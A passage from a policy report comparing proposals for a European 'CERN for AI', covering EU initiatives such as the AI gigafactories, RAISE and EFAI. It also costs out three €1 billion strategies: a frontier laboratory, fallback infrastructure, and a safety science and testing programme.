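Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join as founding members. Other countries could become partial members without voting rights or access to the most sensitive models. For the legal form, the Centre recommends a joint undertaking like EuroHPC, which started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC struggled to hire specialists in 2023 and ended up with only 36 staff, and the Centre warns against copying its restrictive hiring rules.

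#### Rival versions and what the EU has done

By 2024 other proposals for a large European AI project ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. Proposals also differ on the project's purpose. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* calls for a single pan-European research centre and criticises the Commission's initiatives as far too small. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, wants a CERN for AI to be more than a research centre. He sees it as a kind of European constitution in the form of infrastructure, which would settle who owns and governs AI and which communities benefit. His version is closer to Warso's criticism than to the Centre's plan.

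The Commission has taken up the idea piecemeal. In February 2025 von der Leyen likened the gigafactories to a CERN for AI. The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) said they would allow "open, collaborative development of the most complex AI models". But gigafactories are mostly private businesses that rent out machines. The Centre for Future Generations had hoped RAISE could become the research centre of a CERN for AI, but it launched in November 2025 as a network without its own laboratory. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened a competition to fund one project that would train a large European model, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

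EFAI is closer to the original idea because it is meant to be a laboratory with its own researchers. Private partners have committed €800 million of its funding over five years. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its cash budget, about €200 million a year, would be one-fiftieth of the one in the Centre's first proposal, though the promised computing time could be worth the same amount again.

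It still has to establish its legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets several member states run a shared project. The founders could use its statutes to reserve a minimum share of computing time for safety research. If they copied the 25% rule, safety researchers would get 25 million GPU-hours a year, the equivalent of about 2,850 accelerators running constantly.

### What €1 billion would buy

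The comparison below spends €1 billion over five years on each of three strategies.

- **A frontier laboratory** divides the money as Juijn and colleagues do, but with five years of running costs instead of three.
- **Fallbacks and bargaining power** takes €600 million for 120 installations that can each run a model like Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators. Each costs €2.5 million to buy and €500,000 a year to run. Another €200 million adapts 20 open-weight models at €10 million each, and the last €200 million pays engineers and testers €120,000 a year.
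- **Safety science and testing** spends €625 million on staff at €250,000 a year, enough to compete with some companies. It also buys €300 million of computing at €2 per accelerator-hour and leaves €75 million for secure rooms, queries to closed models and small grants.

| | Frontier laboratory | Fallbacks and bargaining power | Safety science and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 80 | About 330 | 500 |
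| Computing | About 27,600 H100-equivalents | 7,680 accelerators at 120 sites | About 3,400 accelerators |
| Likely result | Models better than Mistral Large 4, but behind the frontier | Essential services that survive a cut-off | The largest public group of AI safety researchers in Europe |
| Extra racing pressure | Small at this size | Very small | Close to zero |

The laboratory would have nearly three times the computing power that Mistral used for Large 4. It could do a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about three and a half months, but it would still be behind the frontier. Under the 25% rule, about 20 of its people would do foundational research with 6,900 H100-equivalents. That is twice what the 500 people in the safety programme would have, and probably far more than 20 people could use well.

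The fallback programme would do the most to keep hospitals and ministries running if the US government repeated its June order. It would do less for safety, although its testers could examine the open-weight models that public bodies use.

The safety programme would spend €200 million a year, about twice as much as Britain's public programmes. If half its staff did assessments like METR's at Anthropic, they would have time for about 400 a year. There are fewer frontier models than that to assess, so the limit would be developers' willingness to grant access. If developers stopped granting it, the researchers would have only open-weight models to study, and a European laboratory's own models would become much more valuable to them.

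Hiring is the other difficulty. If the programme added 100 people at the start of each year, it would reach 500 only in the fifth year and would spend €375 million on salaries instead of €625 million. The remaining €250 million could pay for doctoral students and for placements at Britain's institute.
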